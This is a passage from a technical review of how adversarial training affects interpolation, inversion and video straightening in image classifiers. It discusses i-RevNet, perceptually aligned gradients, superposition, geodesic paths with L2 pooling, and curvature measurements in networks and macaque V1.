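The network i-RevNet (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) is a more realistic test of whether keeping all the information is enough. Each of its blocks splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of layers. Because the output includes b, one can recover a by computing F(b) and subtracting it. The version analysed in the paper misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet photographs, against 24.7% for a comparable ResNet, and its inverse recovered photographs with an average relative error of three millionths.

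Jacobsen and colleagues then interpolated between representations of faces, textures and ImageNet photographs. They needed no search, so the result could not depend on a seed or an unfinished optimisation. They describe a milder failure in these sequences than Engstrom and colleagues suggest. The intermediate images were noisy but mostly recognisable, and some changes, such as a rotation in three dimensions, seemed to follow a straight line in the representation. Jacobsen and colleagues set the step sizes by hand, so the sequences give little evidence on whether equal steps in the representation look like equal changes in the image.

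The noise may arise because the network is much more sensitive to some image changes than to others. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of the Jacobian's singular values account for 80% of the sum of their squares, and 10,000 account for 97%. The network barely responds to changes in most of the remaining directions, so its inverse turns tiny differences there into large pixel changes. If the straight line between two representations strays slightly from the representations of natural images, the inverse could magnify the error into visible noise.

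### Removing features that people cannot see

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the better blends to the network no longer using certain features. They compare adversarial training with convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. A network trained not to react to small pixel changes has to rely on other features, which people are more likely to see.

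Tsipras and colleagues proved part of this for an artificial problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are random but shifted very slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can move each feature by 0.08 can reverse the shift in every weak feature while hardly affecting the strong one.

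They proved that in this setting any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples has at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered examples and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases because the classifier then relies on the strong feature.

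Similarly, a linear classifier adversarially trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens gave no weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label. Tsipras and colleagues also made a classifier robust by ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone.

The proof explains why adversarial training discards weak features, but not why the remaining features produce coherent blends. Its trained classifiers are linear, so the pixel blend of the two images would fit every interpolated target. The link to human vision is also an assumption, because a feature can survive small pixel changes without being one that people would use. For example, Terzi and colleagues found that a robust network trained on CIFAR-10 strongly associated frogs with green, which is visible to people but is not enough to recognize a frog.

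### Gradients that people can recognise

Another explanation starts from the finding that a robust network's gradients, which the search follows, trace visible parts of an object. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) describe them geometrically in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. A small change along the surface gives another natural image, while a change that leaves it gives something like static.

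Srinivas and colleagues proved that, when the noise is very small, a network's gradient lies almost entirely along the surface if and only if the network reacts much less to noise that leaves the surface than to noise in general. In the two-number example, the surface is the line n = 0. The invisible direction accounts for 99% of the standard network's squared gradient and 1% of the robust network's. It accounts for the same shares of their squared reactions to random noise.

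They also proved that the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of every image in each class, has gradients that lie along the part of the surface relevant to the label, such as the animal and not the background. The proof assumes that each image divides into relevant and irrelevant pixels, which isn't true of some datasets.

Two further steps are hypotheses. The first is that people find gradients meaningful exactly when the gradients lie along this relevant part, and the second is that robust training moves networks towards such gradients. Srinivas and colleagues support the second by arguing that a classifier must react to differences between natural images to label them correctly, but gains nothing from reacting to changes that move an image off the surface. A penalty on sensitivity should therefore remove reactions to these off-surface changes first.

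Their experiments on CIFAR-10 broadly agree. As they increased the strength of robust training in ResNet-18s, sensitivity to changes off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. They also used LPIPS to compare each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The similarity peaked at an intermediate strength of robust training. If blends depend on these gradients, too much robustness could make the blends worse. Researchers could test this by interpolating in networks trained with different values of ε.

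In this account the network loses something useless, whereas the weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe are useful, and removing them lowers accuracy. Adversarial training may remove both. Accuracy on the full ImageNet fell by 18 points in 2019, which suggests that adversarial training removed at least some useful features there.

The geometric proofs describe gradients at natural images, but the pixel blend of a dog and a cat is not a natural image and lies off the surface. The robust network's gradients lead from this blend to a picture of one animal. This step matters most for interpolation, and neither theorem implies that it should happen.

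Later findings also count against the conjecture by Tsipras and colleagues that robust networks produce smooth sequences because their training shares a structure with that of GANs. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found perceptually aligned gradients in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image. Srinivas and colleagues found them after penalising large gradients. Neither method needs an adversary during training, but both studies examined gradients, not the sequences that prompted the conjecture.

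Aligned gradients might be a side effect of robustness, or they might produce it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the second possibility by training networks on unaltered images only. They rewarded correct labels and also rewarded gradients that pointed in a chosen direction for each class. One choice was the direction from the current image towards a single arbitrary photograph of the class. Another came from a diffusion model. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

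| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack (ℓ2, ε = 0.5) | Under attack (ℓ∞, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one photograph per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Rewarding the gradients more strongly made them look more meaningful and made the networks more robust. At least in these experiments, then, meaningful-looking gradients can cause robustness as well as result from it. Ganz and colleagues also ran the experiments on two other small-image datasets.

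In the second row of the table, the network's gradients were trained to point from an image straight towards one photograph. Moving the image that way produces a pixel blend of the two, yet the training gave the network considerable robustness. Much of the benefit may come from making the gradients orderly, whether or not they are "perceptual" and follow changes a person would recognise. Gradients can also point towards real images even though moving along them produces ghosted ones on the way.

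### Less usable information, better inversion

Inversion works better in robust networks than in standard ones, even though adversarial training makes networks ignore details. Terzi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the information a representation contains from the information the classifier can use.

If a representation multiplies each pixel value by 0.001, anyone who knows the result exactly can recover the image exactly. But if each number also carries a random error much larger than the scaled pixel values, almost nothing about the image can be recovered. Terzi and colleagues similarly measure "effective information" by adding as much noise to the network's weights as they can without harming its classifications much, then estimating how much the noisy representation still reveals about the image. By their approximation, lowering the network's sensitivity lowers its effective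 information. The exact representation can still contain enough information for a search to recover the image.

If robust networks keep information that their own task doesn't need, that information should help with other tasks. Terzi and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on existing representations and found that robust representations did better than standard ones when the new task differed enough from the original.

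They also found that adding noise to the weights once, early in the search during inversion, cut the number of steps from about 8,000 to 200 and gave much better pictures. They suggest that the noise helps the search escape poor solutions. Some of the defects in earlier inversions may therefore have come from the search rather than the representation, and the same could be true of blends.

This account explains why a network that discards detail can be inverted, but it doesn't predict what lies halfway between two images. For example, the scaled copy of the pixels has very little usable information and can be inverted perfectly, yet blending two images in it still produces a double exposure.

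### Features that share directions

The remaining explanation is about how a network stores its features. If each feature corresponds to a direction in the representation, a representation of 2,048 numbers can hold 2,048 features whose directions are all perpendicular. A network can store more features by using directions that aren't perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. The sum r = p + 10n is an extreme case because two features share one number.

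Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit these overlaps by slightly activating many unrelated features so that their combined effect imitates another feature. They tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

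Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. With the same number of patterns, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. An adversarial attack raised the average number of active patterns in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

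Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in the same small networks. Of 100 features, 30 had a strong signal and 70 had a signal thirty times weaker. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training discarded none at two of those levels. The weak features were non-robust by construction, so the experiment shows what happens to non-robust features but not which features of a photograph are non-robust. Elimadi describes the theoretical explanation as conceptual and has not tested it on real networks.

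Superposition could harm blends more than it harms the inversion of single images. The average of two representations contains the features of both images at half strength, so more features are active at once and overlaps between them matter more. None of these studies constructed blends, so this is a conjecture.

Adversarial training appears to reduce the number of features a network stores in some cases and increase it in others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimated this number from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its patterns. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the estimate by up to half in early layers but raised it up to fourfold in deep ones. The increase disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. Across smaller networks, adversarial training led to more features when the task was easy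 and capacity was ample, and to fewer when the task was hard or capacity was limited.

These results don't flatly contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who used a harder dataset and a different measure. But interpolation studies usually take representations from the network's deep layers, where Bereska and colleagues found the increase. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may replace shortcuts with richer features closer to human perception. To check this, they propose training one sparse autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, which could show whether the robust network has new features or only altered versions of the old ones.

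## Shortest paths compared with known image transformations

Hénaff and Simoncelli chose endpoints with a known correct midpoint, which an image of a dog and an image of a cat don't have. One endpoint is a photograph, and the other is the same photograph shifted, rotated or enlarged. If the second is shifted 8 pixels to the right, the middle image should show the photograph shifted 4 pixels to the right.

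The comparison tests whether a network linearises the transformation, meaning that the representation moves along a nearly straight line as the photograph gradually shifts. If it does, the shortest path between the representations of the original and fully shifted photographs passes close to those of the partly shifted ones, and a search for that path should recover the partly shifted photographs.

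### The energy of a path

The search adjusts a whole sequence of images at once. The first and last images, x₀ and x_N, stay fixed. Hénaff and Simoncelli used N = 10 steps, which leaves nine images to find. The search minimises the path energy, the sum of the squared steps in representation space:

$$E_{\text{rep}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \| R(x_n) - R(x_{n-1}) \|_2^2$$

The length of the path, L, is the same sum without the squares. Minimising the length alone would not space the images evenly, because nine near-copies of the first photograph followed by a jump can be as short as a gradual sequence. Squaring penalises large steps. For a two-step path of length 10, steps of 5 and 5 give an energy of 50, while steps of 2 and 8 give 68. In general, L² ≤ N·E_rep, with equality only when all the steps are the same size.

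The energy also makes each image depend on its neighbours. If the neighbours stay fixed, the best representation for the image between them is the midpoint of their representations. Engstrom and colleagues instead gave every image its own target and searched for each image separately.

### Points that no image reaches

If every point on the straight line between the two representations has a matching image, both methods target the same evenly spaced points. Often some points have no matching image. Suppose an image is a single number x, and its representation is the pair (x, x²). The images 0 and 2 have the representations (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the point halfway between them is (1, 2). No image has that representation, because the first coordinate requires x = 1, which gives (1, 1). The attainable representations form a curve, and the shortest path has to follow it.

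With one image between the endpoints, minimising the path energy gives x ≈ 1.37, which is also the image whose representation is closest to (1, 2). With more images, the two methods can give different results, because minimising the path energy adjusts neighbouring images together.

Hénaff and Simoncelli plotted how far three sequences between a photograph and its shifted copy deviated from a straight line in representation space. In a modified network, described below, the shortest path and the true shift deviated slightly, by similar amounts, and the pixel blends deviated much more. The true sequence can also be used to check the search, because a path with a higher energy than the true sequence cannot be the shortest.

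They argue that these paths have an advantage over comparing distances directly, because rescaling or mixing the numbers in a representation can change the distances without losing information, but doesn't change the shortest path. The path stays exactly the same only if the straight line is attainable. In the example above, multiplying the second number by 100 moves the best middle image from 1.37 to 1.41.

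### Choosing one path among many

A network maps many images to the same representation, so many sequences can share the lowest path energy. Hénaff and Simoncelli choose between them with a second energy, computed from the pixels:

$$E_{\text{pix}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \| x_n - x_{n-1} \|_2^2$$

Among the sequences with the lowest representation energy, they look for the one with the lowest pixel energy, which they call a conditional geodesic. The algorithm has five steps:

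1. Fill the sequence with evenly spaced pixel blends, which have the lowest possible pixel energy.
2. Adjust all the intermediate images for 10,000 iterations to minimise the representation energy, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Find the direction that lowers the pixel energy fastest, remove the part of it that lies along the gradient of the representation energy, and take a small step.
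4. Minimise the representation energy again, since the step may have raised it.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the sequence stops changing.

Both the starting sequence and the second energy favour pixel blends. If a pixel blend with an invisible pattern added could fit the shortest path, the method would produce that rather than a clean shifted photograph, so a sequence that reproduces the shift is strong evidence about the representation. A ghosted sequence is weaker evidence, because the search may have stopped too close to its starting point.

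### Too little invariance and too much

A representation is invariant to a change if it stays the same when the image changes in that way. Raw pixels have too little invariance, so the shortest path in pixel space between a photograph and its shifted copy is a series of blends of the two images.

Fourier magnitudes, which measure the strength of each wave in an image but not its position, are too invariant. The true shift doesn't change them (ignoring the edges), so it is a path of length zero. But so is any other path that keeps the magnitudes constant, and the one with the least pixel energy moves each wave to its new position by the shorter route. In an 8-pixel shift, a wave that repeats every 40 pixels moves forward by 8 pixels, while one that repeats every 10 pixels moves back by 2, so the waves don't line up in the middle of the sequence. Hénaff and Simoncelli found this kind of inconsistent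 movement in their synthesised images.

The path test detects both faults, whereas single-image inversion misses the one in raw pixels. But a double exposure can result from too much invariance as well as too little. If a representation were the same for every image, all paths would have zero length and the pixel energy would again select the pixel blends. Single-image inversion would distinguish this case from raw pixels.

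### A shift, a rotation and an enlargement

The main tests used VGG-16, a standard object-recognition network, and took the representation from the third of its five pooling stages. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, this stage outputs 200,704 numbers, more than the photograph itself contains. This representation is much less compressed than the 2,048 numbers that Engstrom and colleagues used.

Hénaff and Simoncelli tested an 8-pixel shift, a 4° rotation and a 10% enlargement. They chose medium-sized changes because any representation passes the test when the change is tiny, and probably none does when it is very large.

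VGG-16 failed all three tests, and its middle frames looked like double exposures. To show the movement over time, Hénaff and Simoncelli took the same row of pixels from every frame and stacked the rows in order. In a true shift, the edges form diagonal lines through the stack, but in VGG-16's sequences these lines were broken.

They suspected max pooling, which here works on 2-by-2 patches and so halves the resolution. Halving the resolution without enough blurring causes aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. They replaced max pooling with L2 pooling:

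$$L_2(x) = \sqrt{g * x^2}$$

L2 pooling squares each activation, averages the squares over a 6 by 6 window with weights g, and takes the square root. The new sequences had few artifacts and closely followed the shift, the rotation and the enlargement. Neither version of the network used adversarial training, so a network's architecture alone can cause ghosting or remove most of it. Hénaff and Simoncelli proposed retraining the network with L2 pooling as a next step.

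Hénaff (2018), in *Testing a mechanism for temporal prediction in perceptual, neural, and machine representations*, checked the shift result with three observers. On each trial, they saw three images for a fifth of a second each and said whether the first or the last was the odd one out. Hénaff used their accuracy to estimate how different neighbouring frames looked. The true shift had the smallest and most regular steps. The pixel blends and the max-pooling sequence had much larger, uneven steps, and the L2-pooling sequence had smaller, more regular steps than either. These results agree with the printed images, but the test covered only one pair of endpoints.

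### How pooling can favour a double exposure

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with a row of pixels that reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling keeps the larger value of each pair and outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. If the pattern moves by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's remedy takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then drops every second value.

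The same pattern shows how pooling affects interpolation. The endpoints are the original row and the same row shifted by two pixels. The correct middle image is the pattern shifted by one pixel, while the pixel blend is a uniform grey of 0.5. The table compares the outputs for these two images with the target, which is the average of the outputs for the endpoints. The L2 version here averages over four pixels with equal weights.

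| Pooling | Target | Pattern shifted by one pixel | Pixel blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Max, then blur | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| L2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

With max pooling, the blend fits the target perfectly and the correct image doesn't, but either alternative reverses this result. Averaging the four pixels without squaring them would give 0.5 in every case, so it could not distinguish the blend from the correct image. Both blurring and a suitable nonlinearity matter in this example.

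The VGG-16 experiment replaced the maximum with a sum of squares and widened the window from 2 to 6 positions at the same time. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly distinguishes two sources of aliasing in pooling layers, the nonlinear operation and the loss of resolution. Running the path test with Zhang's blurred max pooling would help show how much the maximum and the small window each contributed to the ghosting.

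Hénaff and Simoncelli had suggested that better pooling might also improve recognition. Zhang's blurring raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points and made the network up to 2.1 points more likely to give the same label to two shifted copies of an image. But *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that the benefit was much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For unusual images, a one-pixel shift still changed the top label up to 20% of the time.

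Pooling can't explain why Engstrom and colleagues' robust network produced better blends than their standard one, because both had the same architecture. It might still contribute to ghosting in ordinary ResNets, which use max pooling once and also reduce resolution with convolutions that skip positions. Zhang notes that these convolutions have the same aliasing problem. Hénaff and Simoncelli proposed finding paths between different images of the same kind of object, but their published tests don't include such paths, so it is unclear whether L2 pooling would improve a path between a dog and a cat.

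### Network depth and a film scene

Later layers of a network combine information from larger areas of the image, called receptive fields, and apply more nonlinear steps. To separate these two effects, Hénaff and Simoncelli compared the first three pooling stages with receptive fields of about the same size. They widened the L2 pooling window to 36 by 36 positions at the first stage and 18 by 18 at the second, compared with 6 by 6 at the third. The sequences for a shifted photograph still improved from one stage to the next.

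This suggests that the extra nonlinear steps help and that blurring over a larger area is not enough. However, the wider windows may have discarded detail that the first two stages needed. The experiment also gives no evidence about layers beyond the third stage.

They also tried a more natural change, using five frames from the film *Melancholia*. They gave the L2-pooling network only the first and last frames and compared the resulting path with the original scene. The path changed smoothly and captured much of the real movement as the camera turned, whereas the path for raw pixels did not.

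The main error was that the woven back of a chair slid in the wrong direction. The weave had moved by more than half the distance between repeats of its pattern. If a pattern repeats every 10 pixels, for example, moving it 6 pixels to the right gives the same result as moving it 4 pixels to the left, and the shorter path goes left. Hénaff and Simoncelli suggest letting deeper layers determine the overall movement first and earlier layers fill in the detail, but they did not test this.

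### Later uses of the method

The change to the pooling has had more influence than the method that led to it. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) replaced all the max pooling in VGG-16 with L2 pooling when they built a new image-similarity score in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*. They cited the artifacts in the geodesic sequences as a reason.

The method became part of Plenoptic, a software library for testing models of vision with synthesised images. Plenoptic's tutorial *Representational Geodesic* applies it to Fourier magnitudes and to the third pooling stage of VGG-16, but warns that it may not find the most informative path. The VGG-16 example runs for only 25 iterations. Plenoptic (2024) announced that the library would drop the method because it was less stable than its other methods, and moved further work to a separate project. Version 1.3.0 removed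 it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of plenoptic*.

No published study appears to have applied the full method to a current network or used it to compare standard and robust networks. More recent work uses parts of the idea. *Texture Interpolation for Probing Visual Perception* (Vacher, Davila and colleagues, 2020) constructs shortest paths between textures using statistics of a network's activations, which describe a texture without fixing where each detail goes. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) uses shortest-path distances to match the representations of different networks, without synthesising intermediate images.

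*How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) tests whether a learned map can predict how known edits move an image's features in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. For mirror images, the predicted and actual movements were nearly at right angles, so such a map can fail to capture how features respond to a simple transformation. Ordinary path lengths are also the same in both directions, so they can't show whether an encoder's representations favour one direction of change, such as an object appearing, over the reverse. *DiRGeo* (2026) measures this asymmetry.

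## Interpolated frames compared with real video

Film provides a correct midpoint for changes more complicated than a shift or a rotation, because the camera has recorded what happened between any two frames. Hénaff and Simoncelli had earlier used one film scene this way, with a network without robust training. In *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) ran a similar test on 11 clips and compared standard networks with robust ones.

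### Filling in the missing frames

Each clip has 11 greyscale frames. The subjects include rippling water, leaves in the wind, a person walking down a busy street, and the view from a moving camera. Toosi and Issa interpolated between the representations of the first and last frames and inverted the results with Engstrom and colleagues' procedure. They used SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, to compare each constructed frame with the real one.

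The networks were trained on still photographs from the full ImageNet, so the test also extends the interpolation evidence beyond the nine pooled classes. The adversarially trained networks came from Engstrom and colleagues' public software library, so this new test did not use independently trained networks.

Toosi and Issa also tried a simpler kind of robust training, which adds random Gaussian noise to every training image and uses no adversarial attacks. Networks trained this way are normally used in randomised smoothing, which averages their outputs over noisy copies of the input. Toosi and Issa used the networks without this averaging.

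The mean scores below are calculated from the published figures for each clip:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Mean SSIM over 11 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.43% | 0.28 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 58.50% | 0.58 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.80% | 0.53 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 48.29% | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.25 | 39.40% | 0.42 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 23.75% | 0.44 |
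| Gaussian noise, 1 | 10.62% | 0.45 |

Every robust network scored better than the standard one on every clip. Neither making the standard network deeper (a ResNet-152 averaged 0.29) nor training without labels helped much. Classification accuracy doesn't predict these scores well. The network trained with noise at 0.5 mislabels three out of four photographs, yet it recovers the missing frames better than the standard network.

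The weakest results were on "egomotion", a clip filmed by a moving camera. The standard network scored 0.14 on it and the ℓ2 network 0.22. The difference was larger on "smile", where the standard network scored 0.29 and the ℓ2 network 0.81.

Noise training worked here, although it gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits, where the noise was only as large as the attack. Here, a standard deviation of 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1, gives noise with a total length of about 194, compared with the adversary's limit of 3. This length is spread over 150,528 directions, so the part along any single direction is typically only about 0.5, but that may be enough to reduce the network's sensitivity in its worst directions. The network's accuracy is probably low because it has to learn from images that are nearly hidden by the noise.

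### What the SSIM scores measure

Toosi and Issa describe the standard network's frames as blurry and similar to pixel blends. As in the earlier experiments, the cause could be the representation or the seed. SSIM also drops when an image contains fine noise, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a frame has ghosting, noise or some other fault.

A high score can be misleading too. If almost nothing moves during a clip, repeating the first frame would score close to 1. A useful baseline would be the SSIM between the first frame and each real middle frame, but the published tables don't include it. They also leave out the scores of pixel blends for each clip, although a chart shows the average.

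SSIM also penalizes small position errors heavily. If the correct frame is the row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 repeated many times, a sharp copy shifted by one pixel scores almost 0, because its pixel values are no longer correlated with the original's. A uniform grey, which a pixel blend can produce here, also scores almost 0. A camera movement shifts the whole picture, so a sharp frame with a slightly wrong camera position could score badly everywhere. The 0.22 for "egomotion" may therefore reflect misplaced detail as well as ghosting.

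The comparison with real frames is still stronger evidence than a plausible-looking printed sequence, because the network could have produced a smooth sequence that never happened. It shows that, for short natural movements, the midpoint of the line between two images in a robust network's representation space corresponds fairly well to the middle of the movement.

Interpolating between video frames is a different task from blending a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. The first and last frames of a clip share a scene, most of its objects and much of its layout, so the search mainly has to move things a short distance. To blend the dog with the cat, it has to produce an animal that appears in neither photograph. Good scores on video don't measure whether robust networks organise images sensibly over these longer distances, though they make it more plausible.

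### Measuring how much a path bends

Toosi and Issa expected robust networks to recover the frames because they expected the representations of real video to follow straighter paths in these networks. If the representations of the filmed frames are evenly spaced along a straight line, each one matches its interpolated target exactly.

Curvature measures how far a path is from straight. Let r_t be the representation of frame t. The angle between the step into that frame and the step out of it is

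$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{(r_t-r_{t-1})\cdot(r_{t+1}-r_t)}{\|r_t-r_{t-1}\|\,\|r_{t+1}-r_t\|}\right)$$

The curvature of a clip is the average of these angles. An angle of 0° means the path continues in the same direction, and 180° means it reverses.

Suppose a strip of three pixels shows a bright dot that moves from the first pixel to the second and then to the third. The frames are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the two steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between them is 120°. If the representation consists of the light's average position and its variance, the same frames become (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), which lie on a straight line. For a fade from the first frame to the last, with the pixel blend in the middle, the result is the other way round:

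| Sequence | Curvature in pixels | Curvature in position and variance |
|---|---|---|
| The dot moves | 120° | 0° |
| The first image fades into the last | 0° | 90° |

A representation suited to interpolation should straighten real movement and bend fades, which rules out the pixel blend.

In a high-dimensional space, a path whose steps go in random directions has a curvature of about 90°, and a sequence of unrelated random points has a curvature of about 120°. Most studies report the change in curvature from pixels to representation, so a negative number means the path is straighter in the representation. A path whose curvature drops by 30° from 90° still bends by 60° at every frame.

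### Straightening in people and monkeys

Neuroscientists became interested in curvature because straight paths are easier to predict. If a representation moves in a straight line at a steady pace, repeating the last step predicts the next frame. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues looked for such paths in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (2021).

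The researchers recorded groups of up to a few dozen neurons in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys saw single frames in random order, each for a fifth of a second, with a blank screen in between. The researchers then put the responses back in film order. Showing the frames separately removes the effect of neurons' responses to motion, so any straightening must come from how they respond to still images. This makes the results easier to compare with networks that process one image at a time.

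Noise in the recordings can distort estimates of curvature, so Hénaff and colleagues compared each estimate with a simulated group of neurons that had similar noise but kept the curvature of the pixels. Relative to this control, the median curvature of natural clips was 9.9° lower. The effect varied widely, and only 23 of the 127 combinations of clip and neuron group were individually significantly straighter. Fades, which blend the pixels of a clip's first and last frames, became more curved by a median of 24.4°.

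The same group had earlier estimated curvature in human perception from how well people could tell pairs of frames apart, much as Hénaff did for the shifted photograph. This gives a perceptual distance for each pair, and the distances together determine the shape of the path. The average straightening was about 30°, compared with about 10° in V1, and fades again became more curved.

Hénaff and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because they missed the V1 neurons that responded most strongly to the clips, or because later brain areas straighten the path further. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* (Nguyen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next area also straightens the path, but this doesn't by itself show that the path becomes straighter there than in V1.

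A simple model of V1 neurons predicted which natural clips would become straighter (correlation 0.63), but underestimated the straightening, with a median of 0.6° instead of 9.9°. Its most important stage squares the outputs of several filters and adds them up, which closely resembles the L2 pooling that improved the paths in VGG-16.

### Which networks straighten video

Toosi and Issa measured the curvature of the same clips in every layer of their networks. In the standard ResNet-50, curvature dipped only in the earliest layers. In the robust networks, it stayed below that of the pixels, and the largest reductions were near the human figure of 30°. The robust networks also made fades more curved, which fits the absence of ghosting in their interpolated frames.

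Layers with more straightening also predicted V1 recordings better. The correlation between a layer's change in curvature and the share of the neurons' responses it explained was −0.53. Accuracy under attack correlated more weakly with V1 prediction, at 0.28. The robust networks' advantage in V1 didn't extend to later visual areas, where they predicted responses less well.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2026, first presented in 2023) examined a wider range of networks on nearly the same clips. In the layer before the classifier, adversarially trained image classifiers had lower curvature than their standard counterparts. Most of them also had lower curvature than the pixels, while standard classifiers had higher curvature than the pixels. AlexNet, a small, older network, was an exception, since adversarial training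 didn't bring its curvature much below that of the pixels.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, showed the same pattern as convolutional networks. Standard vision transformers increased curvature, and a version trained without labels by a method called DINO increased it somewhat less. An adversarially trained transformer straightened the clips progressively across its layers.

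The task mattered more than the architecture. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. All of them increased curvature, and adversarial training reduced it only slightly. A moving object changes the labels at one position after another, so a map of labels behaves much like the moving dot in pixel space. A straight output would therefore suit this task poorly.

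PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, produced output with almost the same curvature as its input, as a good copy of the video should. Harrington and colleagues then trained a version with a penalty on curvature in one inner layer. This reduced the curvature in that layer but raised the prediction error from 0.00687 to 0.00976. Repeating the previous frame gives a higher error, 0.02122, so this version had still learned to predict movement.

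On a separate collection of videos, the robust ResNet-50 classifier had lower curvature than the standard one, and the probability it assigned to the correct label varied less from frame to frame. But predictions can be stable without a straight path. For example, a representation that makes tiny random movements around one point gives stable predictions and has a curvature of about 120°.

### Robust networks that do not straighten

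The two studies differ on which kinds of robustness produce straightening. Toosi and Issa found straightening after training with Gaussian noise. Harrington and colleagues found none in three of the networks that scored best on photographs corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and fog. One of the three had even undergone a modified form of adversarial training.

These results may be compatible. The noise-trained networks were ResNet-50s trained with heavy noise on every image, while the leaders on the corruption test included large transformers trained by different methods. Low sensitivity in all directions might be what matters, and a network can label foggy and blurred photographs correctly while still reacting strongly to small changes in some directions. Nobody appears to have trained a single architecture in each of these ways and measured the curvature under the same conditions.

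Zhang's blurred pooling, which reduces aliasing, didn't help much either. In a ResNet-50 it lowered curvature only slightly, and the output stayed more curved than the pixels. Hénaff and Simoncelli did get an improvement by changing the pooling in VGG-16, but they used a different pooling operation, looked at a middle layer, and tested simple movements of a photograph. Better pooling may straighten an 8-pixel shift without straightening the whole range of changes in natural video.

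A network called VOneNet has a first stage that imitates V1 with fixed filters and added noise. It resists adversarial attacks better than a standard network does, but Toosi and Issa found that the version built on a ResNet-50 straightened video only in this first stage. Harrington and colleagues saw the same in a version built on another network, where curvature rose sharply once the noise was added. Independent noise on each frame pushes the angles towards 120°, so they also tested the network without it. Curvature in the later layers was then lower, but it still rose after the first stage.

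Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training causes straightening and that robustness alone isn't enough to cause it. Networks trained with noise also straighten their representations, so an adversary isn't necessary. A possible explanation for both findings is that robust training has to shape all the layers, whereas VOneNet gets much of its robustness from a fixed first stage, but neither study tested this.

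Because robust networks ignore small changes, they might more easily straighten clips whose frames lie close together in pixel space. Toosi and Issa tested this by calculating the radius of the smallest sphere that contains all of a clip's frames. Noise-trained networks straightened clips slightly more when the sphere was smaller. Adversarially trained networks showed no relation or the opposite one. The two kinds of training may therefore straighten video for different reasons.

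### When straightness and frame recovery come apart

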